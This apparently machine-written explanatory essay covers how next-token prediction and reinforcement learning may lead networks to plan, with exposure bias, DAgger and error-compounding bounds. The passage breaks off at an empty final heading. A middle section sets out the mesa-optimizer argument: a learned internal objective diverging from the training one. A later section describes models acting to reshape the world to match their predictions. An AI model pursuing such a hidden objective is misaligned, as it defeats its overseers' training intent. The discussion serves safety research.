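# Next-token prediction and closed-loop control as sources of planning in trained models

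## Training by prediction and training by acting

Next-token prediction and closed-loop control are two ways of training a neural network to produce a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the steering commands of a car. In next-token prediction, the network receives the start of a recorded sequence, predicts the next item, and then receives the true next item regardless of its prediction. In closed-loop control, each action the network takes affects the situation in which it must act next. Researchers disagree about how strongly each kind of training pushes a network to plan, meaning to work out later steps before choosing the current one.

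Current language models receive both kinds of training. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) follow what they describe as the standard pipeline of pretraining on recorded sequences, supervised fine-tuning on worked examples, and then reinforcement learning based on rewards for the model's own attempts. If a finished model plans, any of these stages could be responsible.

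Kieto (2026), in *Imitation Learning for Autonomous Driving in CARLA*, trained a small network on about 3.3 hours of driving by the autopilot in CARLA, a driving simulator. The network receives recent camera images, laser-scanner data, speed readings and points that mark the lane ahead, and it outputs throttle, brake and steering values twenty times a second. If it steers too far left during training, its error score rises, but the next image doesn't change because it comes from the recording, in which the autopilot steered correctly. When the network controls the simulated car, the same mistake moves the car, and the next image shows the road from too far left.

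### Predicting recorded sequences

A language model works on tokens, the words, pieces of words and punctuation marks into which software cuts a text. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the tokens so far. The chain rule of probability links these single predictions to the probability of a whole text:

$$P(x_1,\dots,x_T)=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

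If each word is one token, the probability of "turn left here" is the probability of "turn", times that of "left" after "turn", times that of "here" after "turn left". This identity holds for every distribution over sequences. *Thinking into the Future* (2026) notes that left to right is only one way to split up the probability, but it is the usual one for language models.

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) presents a well-known defense of next-token prediction based on the identity before criticizing it. A predictor with the right probabilities at every step reproduces any distribution over sequences exactly, including the distribution of texts whose writers planned every line. For example, the first turn in written directions from a hotel to a station depends on the whole route, so a predictor that gets that turn right on unfamiliar maps must somehow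 have taken the route into account. Producing one token at a time therefore does not rule out planning, and some texts seem to require it. *Autoregressive Modeling with Lookahead Attention* (2023) describes a model that still generates text token by token but adds a limited kind of planning inside each prediction.

The defense shows only that such a predictor exists. It leaves open whether training will find it, and that depends on how training works. The usual method is teacher forcing, in which the model predicts each token from the true tokens before it and never from its own outputs. In Bachmann and Nagarajan's formulation, slightly simplified, training looks for the parameters $\theta$ (the network's adjustable numbers) that maximize

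$$\mathcal{J}_{\text{TF}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(p,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\log P_\theta\left(r_i\mid p,\,r_{<i}\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{D}$ is the distribution of the training data, $p$ is a prompt, $r$ is the recorded response of $L$ tokens, and $r_{<i}$ stands for the true tokens before position $i$. A true token to which the model gave probability 0.5 adds −0.69 to the sum; one to which it gave 0.01 adds −4.6. If the recorded directions begin with "left" and the model strongly favored "right", the sum takes a large penalty at that position, and the next prediction starts from "left" all the same.

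During generation, by contrast, the model produces a token, software appends it to the text, and the model predicts again from the longer text. This is called autoregressive generation. The model draws each new token $\hat r_i$ from $P_\theta(\cdot\mid p,\hat r_{<i})$, where the hat marks tokens the model produced. So even a model whose training was entirely open-loop, meaning that its outputs never affected its later inputs, runs in a loop when it generates text.

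Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish teacher-forced training from generation because the two can fail separately. A good predictor may make further errors after one mistake during generation, since it must continue from a prefix unlike those in its training (a mismatch known as exposure bias). Teacher forcing may also fail to produce a good predictor in the first place, and then checking and backtracking during generation cannot recover a plan that the model never learned.

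On recorded frames that Kieto held back from training, the driving network's steering differed from the autopilot's by about 0.013 on average, on a scale from −1 to 1. Kieto points out that this measures accuracy only in places where the autopilot had been, and does not by itself show whether the network can drive. With no other traffic on the road, the network drove for hours without a collision, on routes from its training and on others. The evidence is Kieto's own observations of these runs, not a controlled benchmark, but it is enough to refute the idea that a model trained open-loop must fail once the loop closes.

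### Acting and living with the result

Reinforcement learning has its own vocabulary. The network is a policy, a rule that takes in the current state and gives a probability to each possible action. Everything that responds to its actions is the environment, and a reward is a number that scores what happened. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, use the standard formal model, a Markov decision process, which runs as follows. The environment begins in a state $x_1$. At each step $h$ the policy $\pi$ draws an action $a_h$, the environment returns a reward $r_h$, and it draws the next state $x_{h+1}$ from a distribution that depends on both $x_h$ and $a_h$. After $H$ steps the episode ends. The resulting sequence is a rollout, and the value of the policy is its expected total reward:

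$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}r_h\right]$$

The teacher-forced objective averages over a fixed dataset $\mathcal{D}$, while $J(\pi)$ averages over the states that the policy itself brings about. Training on $J(\pi)$ is closed-loop because changing the policy also changes the states on which it is scored.

For a car, the reward might be progress along the route minus a penalty for collisions. Braking now reduces progress but may prevent a crash three seconds later, which is sixty actions away at twenty decisions a second. The total reward includes both effects, which is the main reason to expect closed-loop training to favor planning.

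A language model fits the same scheme. Nie (2026), in *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens*, treats the prompt plus the tokens so far as the state and the next token as the action, so a complete answer is one rollout. The environment is fairly simple here, since the next state is just the old text with one more token. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies the environment with whatever evaluates the answer, most often a reward model, a separate network that imitates human ratings. The environment becomes more complex when the model can run code or open web pages, because the text then also contains results that the model did not write.

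The term "open loop" also has other uses. In robotics, as in *Behavioral Cloning Mystery* (2026), an open-loop policy carries out several actions in a row before taking a new observation. In self-driving research, open-loop evaluation compares a model's output with a recorded drive. *LaWanle* (2026) reports that open-loop and closed-loop evaluation rank the same planners differently on one driving benchmark. Both uses concern how a model runs or is tested, rather than how it is trained, so a model trained open-loop can still take a new observation before every action, as Kieto's does.

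### Who produced the inputs, and what supplies the score

Many training methods lie between pure prediction and reinforcement learning. Nie sorts them by where the training states come from and what supplies the signal.

| Method | Who produced the inputs | What supplies the score | The driver model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning (with text, teacher forcing) | The expert | Agreement with the expert's recorded action | Copies the autopilot's steering on recorded frames |
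| Offline reinforcement learning | Whoever drove in the recordings | Rewards stored with the recordings | Studies a log in which good trips have high scores and crashes have low ones |
| Expert correction | The learner | The action the expert would have taken there | Steers, while an instructor notes the right action at every moment |
| Reinforcement learning | The learner | Reward for results | Steers, and gains or loses by what happens |

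Behavior cloning trains a model to act by supervised prediction of an expert's recorded actions. *Flow-ERD* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, states that behavior cloning on logged driving is teacher forcing. The training problem is the same as in next-token prediction, with steering commands in place of tokens.

Offline reinforcement learning also trains on fixed recordings but adds rewards. Driving research often uses something similar. *LaWanle* reports that most further training of driving models still uses logged states, and that two systems, AutoVLA and Alpamayo-R1, train on such states with rule-based scores of proposed trajectories as rewards.

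The best-known form of expert correction is the DAgger algorithm. The learner acts, and the expert labels every state the learner reaches with the action the expert would have taken. *Rectify, Don't Regret* (2026) notes that the method is hard to scale because it needs so much labeling. On-policy distillation is a version for language models that takes fewer resources, in which a stronger model grades each token of the learner's own output. The training of Qwen3, MiMo and GLM-5 included on-policy distillation, according to *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026).

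Expert correction counts as closed-loop training, since the learner's actions determine its inputs. Yet its scoring need not take later consequences into account any more than scoring in behavior cloning does. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* set the discount factor, the weight on later rewards, to zero, so each token was graded without regard to what it led to. This still raised an 8-billion-parameter model from 60 to 70 percent on a set of competition mathematics problems. The teacher could already solve such problems, and its grades may well have reflected its own reasoning. Offline reinforcement learning is the reverse case, because a late crash can lower the score of an early action even though the learner did none of the driving. The claim that closed-loop training teaches planning could therefore be about the learner's inputs or about how its actions are scored, and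 an experiment that compares behavior cloning with full reinforcement learning changes both at once.

Nie tried to show that the source of the inputs matters in itself. Overly aggressive fine-tuning had lowered a small language model's score on school mathematics problems from 44.8 to 42.0 percent. Nie used this damaged model as a teacher to write continuations of a student's partial answers, and the student scored 46.6 percent, even though it had no other teacher. But the gain over the undamaged model was 1.8 points, on one model and one set of problems, and Nie's main results do not include a student that learned from the teacher's own answers instead. Without that comparison, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from using the student's own states.

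### Three grades of planning

Planning means computing later steps or their consequences and using the result to choose the current step. Behavior alone rarely shows whether a network does this, just as watching a driver brake before a bend rarely shows whether the driver worked out how fast the car can take it or braked out of habit on seeing a warning sign. Researchers therefore also examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output.

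The weakest evidence of planning is that a model's activations represent a future step. *Alternatives To Next Token Prediction In Text Generation* (Wyatt, Joshi and Salim, 2025), a survey, describes work on GPT-J-6B, an older language model, in which a simple readout of the middle layers could predict tokens two or three positions ahead. It concludes that the model is "actively planning ahead". That conclusion is too strong, because information about the future can be present in the activations just because it is easy to predict, and have no influence on what the network does now. Kieto's network, for example, receives 25 points along the lane at two-meter intervals, so its input already contains about the next fifty meters of road. A readout would very likely find the coming bend in its activations even if the steering ignored it.

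A stronger finding is that the network uses the future step it represents. A researcher can test this by overwriting activations that encode a left-hand bend ahead with those for a right-hand bend. If the car immediately changes position in its lane, the represented future step helped determine the present one. This meets the definition of planning, although the network may have evaluated only one possible future.

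Learned search, the strongest grade, is a procedure inside the network that compares several courses of action and selects one. A driver model with learned search would work out the consequences of overtaking a truck and of staying behind it, and then choose. If the network searched in pursuit of its own objective, AI safety researchers would call it a mesa-optimizer.

Planning does not always need search. In a puzzle from Bachmann and Nagarajan, several paths lead out from a starting point, but only one reaches the goal. A solver can search by following every path and picking the one that reaches the goal, or it can start at the goal and trace the single path back to the start, with no alternatives to weigh. Both methods work out the later steps before the first move, and both give the same answer. A correct first move therefore does not show that a network searched. Evidence of search would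 have to include signs of paths that the network worked out and rejected.

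## Why varied tasks are thought to favor learned search

A network that searches needs parameters to implement the search and computation to explore paths it then rejects. Training will produce such a network only if search improves the training score more than simpler uses of the same capacity would. In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues argue that search is more likely to do so as tasks become more varied.

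"Risks from Learned Optimization" defines an optimizer as a system that searches through possibilities for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, is an optimizer because it searches for parameter settings that improve the training score. In the paper's terms, gradient descent is the base optimizer, and any searching network it produces is a mesa-optimizer. The definition depends on what happens inside a system, so a bottle cap is not an optimizer. Its designer searched for a way to keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself runs no search.

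The distinction matters for safety because the objective inside the network may differ from the one used in training. Suppose an agent is trained to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It might learn to search for routes to red things, which would earn a perfect score in training but fail if the doors were blue.

### Spending optimization in training or at run time

The argument assumes that performing well takes some minimum amount of optimization. Hubinger and colleagues measure optimization in bits, where each bit halves the set of candidate policies. If one in every 1,024 policies drives a car acceptably, finding one takes ten halvings, or ten bits.

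The next premise is that training can do this work in advance, leaving the network with ready-made rules, or the network can do some of it at run time, for each case it is given. Tic-tac-toe needs only a few rules, so training can supply them all. Chess has far too many positions for that, and the strongest chess programs of 2019 combined a hand-written search with what their networks had learned.

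The two places differ in how far the effort stretches. Suppose a driver model must cope with $N$ towns, each of which needs its own driving rules. Training has to divide its effort among all of them. A model that works out what to do on arrival can spend its whole run-time effort on the town it is in. Hubinger and colleagues put this into a formula for the amount of run-time optimization that training should favor:

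$$x^*=\arg\max_x\;\frac{P-f(x)}{N}+x$$

Here $P$ is the total optimization that training applies, in bits, which they take to be roughly proportional to the number of training steps. The network applies $x$ bits to each case at run time, and $f(x)$ is the part of $P$ needed to build a network that can do this. The remainder, $P-f(x)$, goes into ready-made rules and is divided equally among the $N$ cases. The best value, $x^*$, maximizes the total optimization each case receives. $f(x)$ cannot exceed $P$, and the network's computing power at run time limits $x$.

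Some invented numbers show how the formula behaves. Let $P$ be 1,000 bits, let each bit of run-time search cost 20 bits of training, so that $f(x)=20x$, and let $x$ go no higher than 50. The total for each case is then

$$\frac{1000-20x}{N}+x=\frac{1000}{N}+\left(1-\frac{20}{N}\right)x$$

Each extra bit of search uses 20 bits of training, which would otherwise have given each of the $N$ cases $20/N$ bits of rules. With fewer than 20 cases, each case would lose more than the one bit it gains, so the best $x$ is 0. With more than 20, each case would lose less than one bit, so the best $x$ is 50.

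| Number of distinct cases | Bits per case without search ($x=0$) | Bits per case with full search ($x=50$) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 50 |
| 20 | 50 | 50 |
| 100 | 10 | 50 |

The sudden switch at 20 comes from the assumption that every bit of search adds the same penalty. If each further bit adds a larger penalty than the last, search increases gradually with variety. For example, if the total penalty is $f(x)=x^2$, the best $x$ is $N/2$ until it reaches a limit, so the best amount of search is 5 bits for 10 cases and 20 bits for 40.

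The formula assumes that each of the $N$ cases needs a completely different policy. If 100 towns fall into five groups, and the towns in each group share the same rules, $N is 5$ rather than 100, and the best amount of search in the first example drops back to zero. Variety therefore favors search only when no shared rule covers the different cases. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that $N$ is somewhat vague, because one can divide the same environment into cases at several levels of detail.

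They also assume that the cost of building a search procedure hardly depends on $N$, since search is a general method that looks much the same everywhere. This seems to me the weakest premise—

a search has to predict what each action would lead to, and if every town has its own traffic rules, the network must learn or infer those as well. If the cost were $2Nx$, which is the same $20x$ as before when there are 10 towns, the total for each case would be $P/N-x$, and search would never pay, however many towns there were. The argument works best where the cases differ in layout but share the rules that govern what happens next, as chess positions do.

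### Compression, human modeling and the authors' caveats

Hubinger and colleagues give two further reasons to expect search, and neither depends on a large $N$. One is compression. Training tends to favor simpler networks, partly because a network has limited capacity and partly because many training methods penalize complexity. A general procedure for solving mazes can be shorter than a list of every turn through one long maze. A strong enough preference for short descriptions could therefore produce a maze solver even if training contained only one maze. Data with no structure, such as labels for random noise, can't be compressed in this way.

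The other reason is that the network may have to predict human behavior. People often choose actions by weighing alternatives, so a network that predicts this behavior well may need some way to reason about optimization, which it could then use for its own choices. This could happen even when the task isn't explicitly about people, as long as people produced the training data.

The paper calls its formula a toy model and lists reasons search might not appear even where it would help. Gradient descent moves in small steps, and half a search procedure may be no better than none, so training may never reach the complete one. A penalty on computing time favors rules worked out in advance. Built-in search, like that of the chess programs, reduces what the network would gain by learning its own. The ability to store intermediate results, however, favors learned search because it gives the network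 more time to finish a long computation.

### What each kind of training gives credit for

Hubinger and colleagues wrote mainly about reinforcement learning, though they expected that other kinds of training could also produce mesa-optimizers. Whether the argument extends to prediction depends on what earns a better score. The gradient, the direction in which training adjusts the parameters, makes this explicit. For teacher forcing it is

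$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{J}_{\text{TF}}=\mathbb{E}_{(p,r)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{L}\nabla_\theta\log P_\theta(r_i\mid p,r_{<i})\right]$$

and for reinforcement learning the standard policy gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta J(\pi_\theta)=\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{h=1}^{H}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_h\mid x_h)\sum_{k=h}^{H}r_k\right]$$

Teacher forcing and the policy gradient both add up adjustments that make particular tokens or actions more likely. Teacher forcing gives the adjustment for each recorded token a weight of one. The policy gradient weights the adjustment for each action by the total reward from that step onward, so a crash lowers the weight of the earlier swerve that caused it.

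Suppose a model writing directions from a hotel to a station gives "left" and "right" a probability of 0.5 each as the first word. In the recordings, 40 percent of the directions begin with "left". When the model completes the directions itself, they get a walker to the station 80 percent of the time if they begin with "left" and 30 percent if they begin with "right". Teacher forcing on these recordings lowers the probability of "left" toward 0.4. Reinforcement learning with a reward for arrival keeps raising it as long as "left" works better.

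The policy gradient reinforces actions based on the reward that follows them, however the network chose them. A habit that leads to the right turn is reinforced as much as a calculation that does. Reinforcement learning therefore favors actions with good consequences, but the diversity argument is needed to explain why a network would work out those consequences in advance.

Teacher forcing can reward planning even though it gives a model no credit for the consequences of its outputs. *How LLMs are and are not myopic*, a 2023 essay, points out that predicting a good player's next chess move may require working out how the opponent would reply. In that case, the loss on that one move is enough to reward looking ahead.

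### How later losses reach earlier activations

Prediction is also less short-sighted than its name suggests, because of how transformers work. A transformer, the usual design for language models, computes a set of activations at each position in the text, and later positions can read them through a mechanism called attention. An error at a later token can therefore change what the network computes at an earlier one. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, write the gradient of the total loss as

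$$\nabla_\theta\ell=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=i}^{n}\nabla_{\theta_i}\ell_j$$

where $\ell_j$ is the loss at position $j$ and $\theta_i$ stands for the parameters as the network uses them at position $i$. The terms with $j$ greater than $i$ adjust the computation at one position to reduce losses at later ones.

These terms can lead to what Wu and colleagues call pre-caching, in which the network computes something of no use for the present token because a later one will need it. In the alternative, which they call breadcrumbs, features computed for the present token happen to help later. To distinguish the two, they trained some networks without the later-loss terms. On an artificial task that required adding the sines of ten earlier values, ordinary networks computed the sines in advance and solved the task almost perfectly, while networks trained without the later-loss terms did little better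 than always answering zero.

With ordinary text the difference was much smaller. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 without the later-loss terms. A version that could not read earlier positions had a loss of 5.33, so most of the benefit of earlier text came from breadcrumbs, which are features computed for the current prediction that also help later ones. The gap between normal training and training without the later-loss terms grew with size in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, found a far larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 without those terms. The importance of pre-caching, or computing features specifically for later predictions,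 therefore varies with the model and the data.

Preparing for later tokens also seems to compete with predicting the current one. In *The State-Prediction Separation Hypothesis*, Monea, Godey and colleagues (2026) gave transformers separate positions for the two jobs. This lowered the loss at all five sizes tested, up to 1.7 billion parameters. A control with the same extra computation but no separation also lowered the loss, but by about 0.02 less at each size.

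Pre-caching stores a result for a later prediction, and that result need not affect the present one, so pre-caching alone is not planning. The training that produces it also does not reward the network for steering the text toward tokens that are easier to predict. A reader's comment on *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains why with a model in three parts. One part, $f$, summarizes the input. A second, $g_1$, uses the summary to predict a token $z_1$, and a third, $g_2$, uses the summary and the true $z_1$ to predict $z_2$. Training adjusts $f$ to reduce errors on $z_2$, which may make the prediction of $z_1$ less accurate. But even if $z_2$ is always easy to predict when $z_1$ is 0, that does not lead training to make $g_1$ favor 0, because $g_2$ receives the true $z_1$ whatever $g_1$ predicts.

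### Whether a predictor is indifferent to consequences

*How LLMs are and are not myopic* calls this property consequence-blindness. The training data already exists, so the model's outputs cannot change it. The simulator view of language models builds on this point. It holds that a model trained purely on prediction learns patterns in how texts unfold and can use them to continue a text about almost anyone. The model can produce the words of a scheming general, and then those of the general's enemy, without sharing the aims of either. On this view, the planning belongs to the simulated character, and training gives the model no reason to make the world more predictable.

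According to the essay, this describes the training objective and does not guarantee what the trained network will do. A network might acquire aims that its training never specifically rewarded. Consequence-blindness also partly breaks down, according to the essay, once models train on text that models wrote.

*Predictive Minds* (Kulveit, von Stengel and Leventov, 2023) centers on that exception. It draws on active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an organism reduces the mismatch between what it predicts and what it senses by revising its predictions and by acting to change what it senses. Language models already act in a sense, because people publish the models' outputs and carry out their suggestions. In 2023, though, models mostly lacked a fast way for the results to feed back into training. Kulveit and colleagues expected three such feedback loops, each tighter than the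 last: model-written web pages in the next model's training data, fine-tuning on conversations with users, and continuous learning from live use. They predict that once the loop is closed, models would tend to change the world to fit their predictions.

An earlier essay on the same ideas, *Why Simulator AIs want to be Active Inference AIs*, describes how this could happen without the model intending it. A model finds a good way to explain a formula, people repeat it in papers and blogs, and the next model's training strengthens the computation that produces the explanation. The essay labels its predictions about closed loops as speculative.

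The mechanism is plausible, but it supports planning less strongly than it supports influence. Within each training run the text is fixed, and the model is rewarded for matching it. Over several generations of models, phrases and explanations that spread would become more common, but a catchy explanation can spread without any network predicting that it will. Continuous learning would shorten the delay, but unlike the policy gradient, a loss that only measures agreement with incoming text would still not trace a later result back to the output that caused it.

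### Which premises depend on acting

Much of the diversity argument also applies to prediction. Accurate prediction requires a minimum amount of optimization too, and a predictor can rely on rules learned in training or on computation at run time. If recorded directions come from a million different maps, rules for one map are of little use on the next, but a procedure for finding routes would help with all of them. The compression argument does not depend on who produced the inputs. The human-modeling argument fits text prediction especially well because people wrote so much of the text. A network that learns a solitary puzzle by trial and error has no people to model.

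During training, a network that acts can reach situations that nobody recorded, including those its own mistakes create, and is scored on how it handles them. For a predictor, $N$ counts only the variety in the recordings, and text may or may not contain enough of it.

The premise that more optimization brings a better score is the one that most clearly assumes the model is acting. A better plan tends to bring an agent a better result, but it helps a predictor only if the author of the text followed that plan. A network that predicts beginners' chess games would do badly if it searched for the strongest move and predicted it. It would do better if it learned which blunders beginners make, and any search it ran would have to help estimate what the player was likely to see.

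Predicting text can also require more search than writing it did. Critics of the simulator view point to text that contains a cryptographic hash, a code computed from a password, followed by the password itself. The writer started with the password and could easily compute the hash. A predictor that reads from left to right sees the hash first, and because hashes are extremely hard to reverse, it would have to search through possible passwords to get the next token right.

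## When a model must continue from its own mistakes

Exposure bias is the mismatch between training on true prefixes and generating from the model's own. Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, make it exact by comparing two sums over $T$ tokens:

$$E_{\text{train}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim o}\left[\ell(s_t)\right]\qquad\qquad E_{\text{gen}}=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbb{E}_{s_t\sim p_\theta}\left[\ell(s_t)\right]$$

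Here $\ell(s)$ measures how far the model's prediction after the prefix $s$ lies from that of the true source $o$, and it is zero when they agree. Teacher forcing minimizes the first sum, in which the source wrote the prefixes. The second sum gives the error during generation, when the model $p_\theta$ wrote them. A perfect predictor would score zero on both, so exposure bias can only amplify flaws that the predictor already has. (Even a perfect predictor can mistake its own action for evidence about a hidden fact, but that is a different problem.)

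An early remedy was to feed the model some of its own words during training. In *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015) chose at random, before each prediction, whether the network received the true previous word or its own guess. It always received the true word at first, and less often as training went on. On an image-captioning task, this raised a score for agreement with human captions from 89.5 to 92.1. Feeding the network only its own words from the beginning lowered the score to 49.7, because an untrained network writes nonsense and learns little from it. Replacing the network's guesses with random words gave 90.9, so about half the gain came from simply corrupting the input.

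In scheduled sampling, the target word stays the same even when the network's own output changes the prefix. If the recorded caption is "a dog on a sofa" and the network writes "a small", the next target is still "on", although "dog" would be the sensible continuation. *How (not) to Train your Generative Model* (2015) describes the method as a "symptomatic treatment".

### The formula for compounding errors

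A short calculation is behind much of the worry about long outputs. If a model makes a mistake at each step with probability $\varepsilon$, its chance of completing $T$ steps without one is

$$(1-\varepsilon)^T$$

If a model errs at each step with independent probability $\varepsilon$, it completes $T$ steps without error with probability $(1-\varepsilon)^T$. A model that gets 99 percent of its steps right would therefore complete a 200-step task without error about 13 percent of the time. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, link this reasoning to a 2023 talk by Yann LeCun with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed". They point out that the formula can also support optimism. A gain in accuracy that looks trivial on a short test can let the model finish tasks ten times as long. The length at which it still succeeds half the time is $\ln 0.5/\ln(1-\varepsilon)$,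 which is 69 steps when $\varepsilon$ is 1 percent and 693 when it is 0.1 percent.

The formula assumes that the error rate stays constant whatever happened before, and that the model never recovers from a mistake. The first assumption looks too generous. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports an error rate of 3.1 percent after a correct reasoning step and 8.9 percent after a wrong one. Errors might cluster simply because some problems are harder than others, so these figures alone don't prove that one error causes the next. But if it does, the rate can climb quickly. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) sketches a model in which every expected past error adds a fixed amount $c$ to the chance of a new one, so that the error rate at step $t$ is

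$$q_t\approx \bar q\,(1+c)^{t-1}$$

where $\bar q$ is the rate with a clean history. If $\bar q$ and $c$ are both 0.01, the rate reaches 7.2 percent by step 200. The paper does not fit $c$ to data, so this is an illustration only.

The assumption of no recovery errs in the other direction, by overstating failure. A driver who misses a turn can still arrive, and a writer can correct a sentence. Some tasks, though, do not allow recovery. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a language model compute MD5, a scrambling procedure in which one wrong bit ruins the result, through 196 tool calls that each depended on earlier ones. By the formula, such a chain would fail more often than it succeeded if the error rate per call were above about 0.35 percent. Comparing repeated answers to the elementary operations improved reliability by lowering $\varepsilon$, without giving the model any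 way to recover later.

### Quadratic growth, and how DAgger avoids it

The formula gives the chance of a flawless run. For a driving network, the number of mistakes matters more, and here the standard result is a theorem by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restate it as follows. Let each step cost between 0 and 1, and let a cloned policy $\hat\pi$ disagree with the expert $\pi^*$ on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of the states the expert visits. Then the total costs $C$ satisfy

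$$C(\hat\pi)\le C(\pi^*)+T^2\varepsilon$$

The number of mistakes can grow with the square of $T$ because there are $T$ occasions to make a first mistake, and each can spoil up to $T$ later steps. Suppose a network errs on 1 percent of familiar frames, and that after its first error it never returns to familiar road and gets every later step wrong. Over 200 steps it would make about 114 mistakes on average, compared with 2 if errors had no effect on later steps. When $\varepsilon$ is very small, the average is close to $T^2\varepsilon/2$, so a drive twice as long produces about four times as many mistakes. Ross and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Matti Kääriäinen that finds the same growth in plain sequence prediction, where the model is given the correct previous output during training.

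This is a worst case. Small steering errors on an empty road are easy to correct, which is presumably why Kieto's cloned network didn't crash.

DAgger addresses the problem by changing the training set. It trains its first policy to copy recordings of the expert. In each round, the learner acts, the expert labels the states it reaches, and DAgger trains a new policy on all the labeled states so far. At the end, it keeps the policy that does best on validation data.

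If the network drifts toward the curb, the next training set contains views from near the curb, each labeled with the steering command that would bring the car back. The extra cost is then at most about $uT\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on states the learner visits and $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the expert takes over afterward. If the expert can always recover from a mistake after five bad steps, then $u=5$, and the bound for 200 steps with a 1 percent error rate is 10. If one wrong action sends the car off a cliff, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound is again proportional to $T^2$. Ross and colleagues found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in a kart-racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros.

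DAgger needs an expert who knows the right action in every state, including absurd ones. Occasionally the labels are already available. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026) applies DAgger to a system that collects several passages to answer a question, and the list of correct passages supplies a label at every stage, even after the system has fetched a wrong one. With open-ended text, the expert is usually a stronger language model, as in on-policy distillation, and its labels may be poor when the learner's text is very unlike what the expert would write. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) treats this as a trade-off. Prefixes from the learner are more like the text it will have to continue in use, but prefixes closer to the teacher's own writing get more reliable labels.

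### Whether length itself is the problem

For years the $T^2$ bound seemed to show that behavior cloning was unsuited to long tasks. Foster and colleagues dispute this. They analyze cloning with log loss, the loss that next-token prediction uses, and compare the learned policy's expected total reward $J$ with the expert's. In the simplest case, where the expert always takes the same action in the same state, they show that up to constant factors and with high probability

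$$J(\pi^*)-J(\hat\pi)\;\lesssim\;\frac{R\,\log|\Pi|}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded runs, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and $R$ is the largest total reward a run can earn. The older analysis had an additional factor of $T$ on the right. In the new bound, the length of a run does not appear at all.

In a simple version of the argument, suppose a candidate policy would depart from the expert somewhere in one drive out of ten. The chance that it agrees with the expert throughout 100 recorded drives is $0.9^{100}$, or about 1 in 38,000, whether a drive lasts a minute or an hour. Training therefore rules out nearly all such candidates, and the policies that remain depart from the expert on few drives. The $T^2\varepsilon$ bound is still correct, but it takes the error rate per step as given. Foster and colleagues instead hold the number of recordings fixed,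 and a longer recording contains more decisions that can expose a bad candidate.

The result depends on several assumptions. The set of candidates must contain the expert, and training must find the policy with the lowest loss, which next-token training fails to do on some lookahead tasks. The policy must also use the same parameters at every step. If each step had its own rule, a longer drive would require learning more rules, and the factor of $T$ would return. The total reward must not grow with length either. If it does, the loss of reward grows linearly with $T$ for a deterministic expert and can grow quadratically for a stochastic one. Under these assumptions, and without further ones about the candidates, Foster and colleagues also prove that no expert-correction method can improve on cloning with log loss. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the gap to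 the expert did not widen as runs got longer. The result for small text models was similar but less clear-cut.

For language models, the assumption most likely to fail is that the candidate models include the source, because no network of limited size matches the distribution of everything people write. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) studies this case, which statisticians call misspecification. It measures the difference between two distributions over whole sequences with the squared Hellinger distance, which is zero when the distributions are identical. If the best available model is at distance $d^2$ from the source, next-token prediction can choose one at a distance proportional to $\min(1,\,T d^2)$, where $T$ is the sequence length. The error can therefore grow with length even though a better model was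 available.

A model can have lower next-token loss than another and still make mistakes in far more of its texts, as an invented example shows. Model A continues 99 percent of prompts perfectly, and on the other 1 percent its loss is 1 per token higher than it should be. Model B writes about one wrong token in every 200, whatever the prompt. The excess loss per token is 0.01 for A and 0.005 for B, so training on next-token prediction would favor B. But A would write flawlessly for 99 percent of prompts, while fewer than 1 percent of B's 1,000-token texts would have no wrong tokens. Adding up token losses gives the same total whether the errors are concentrated in a few texts or scattered through all of them.

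Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any objective that adds up a separate loss for each step has this weakness. This includes the objectives of expert-correction methods such as DAgger, so letting the learner act does not solve the problem in general. A different statistical method avoids the growth in error in principle, but it is impractical to compute. They also show that, under a standard assumption from cryptography, no efficient algorithm can remove the growth for one simple family of models.

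### What happens in real models

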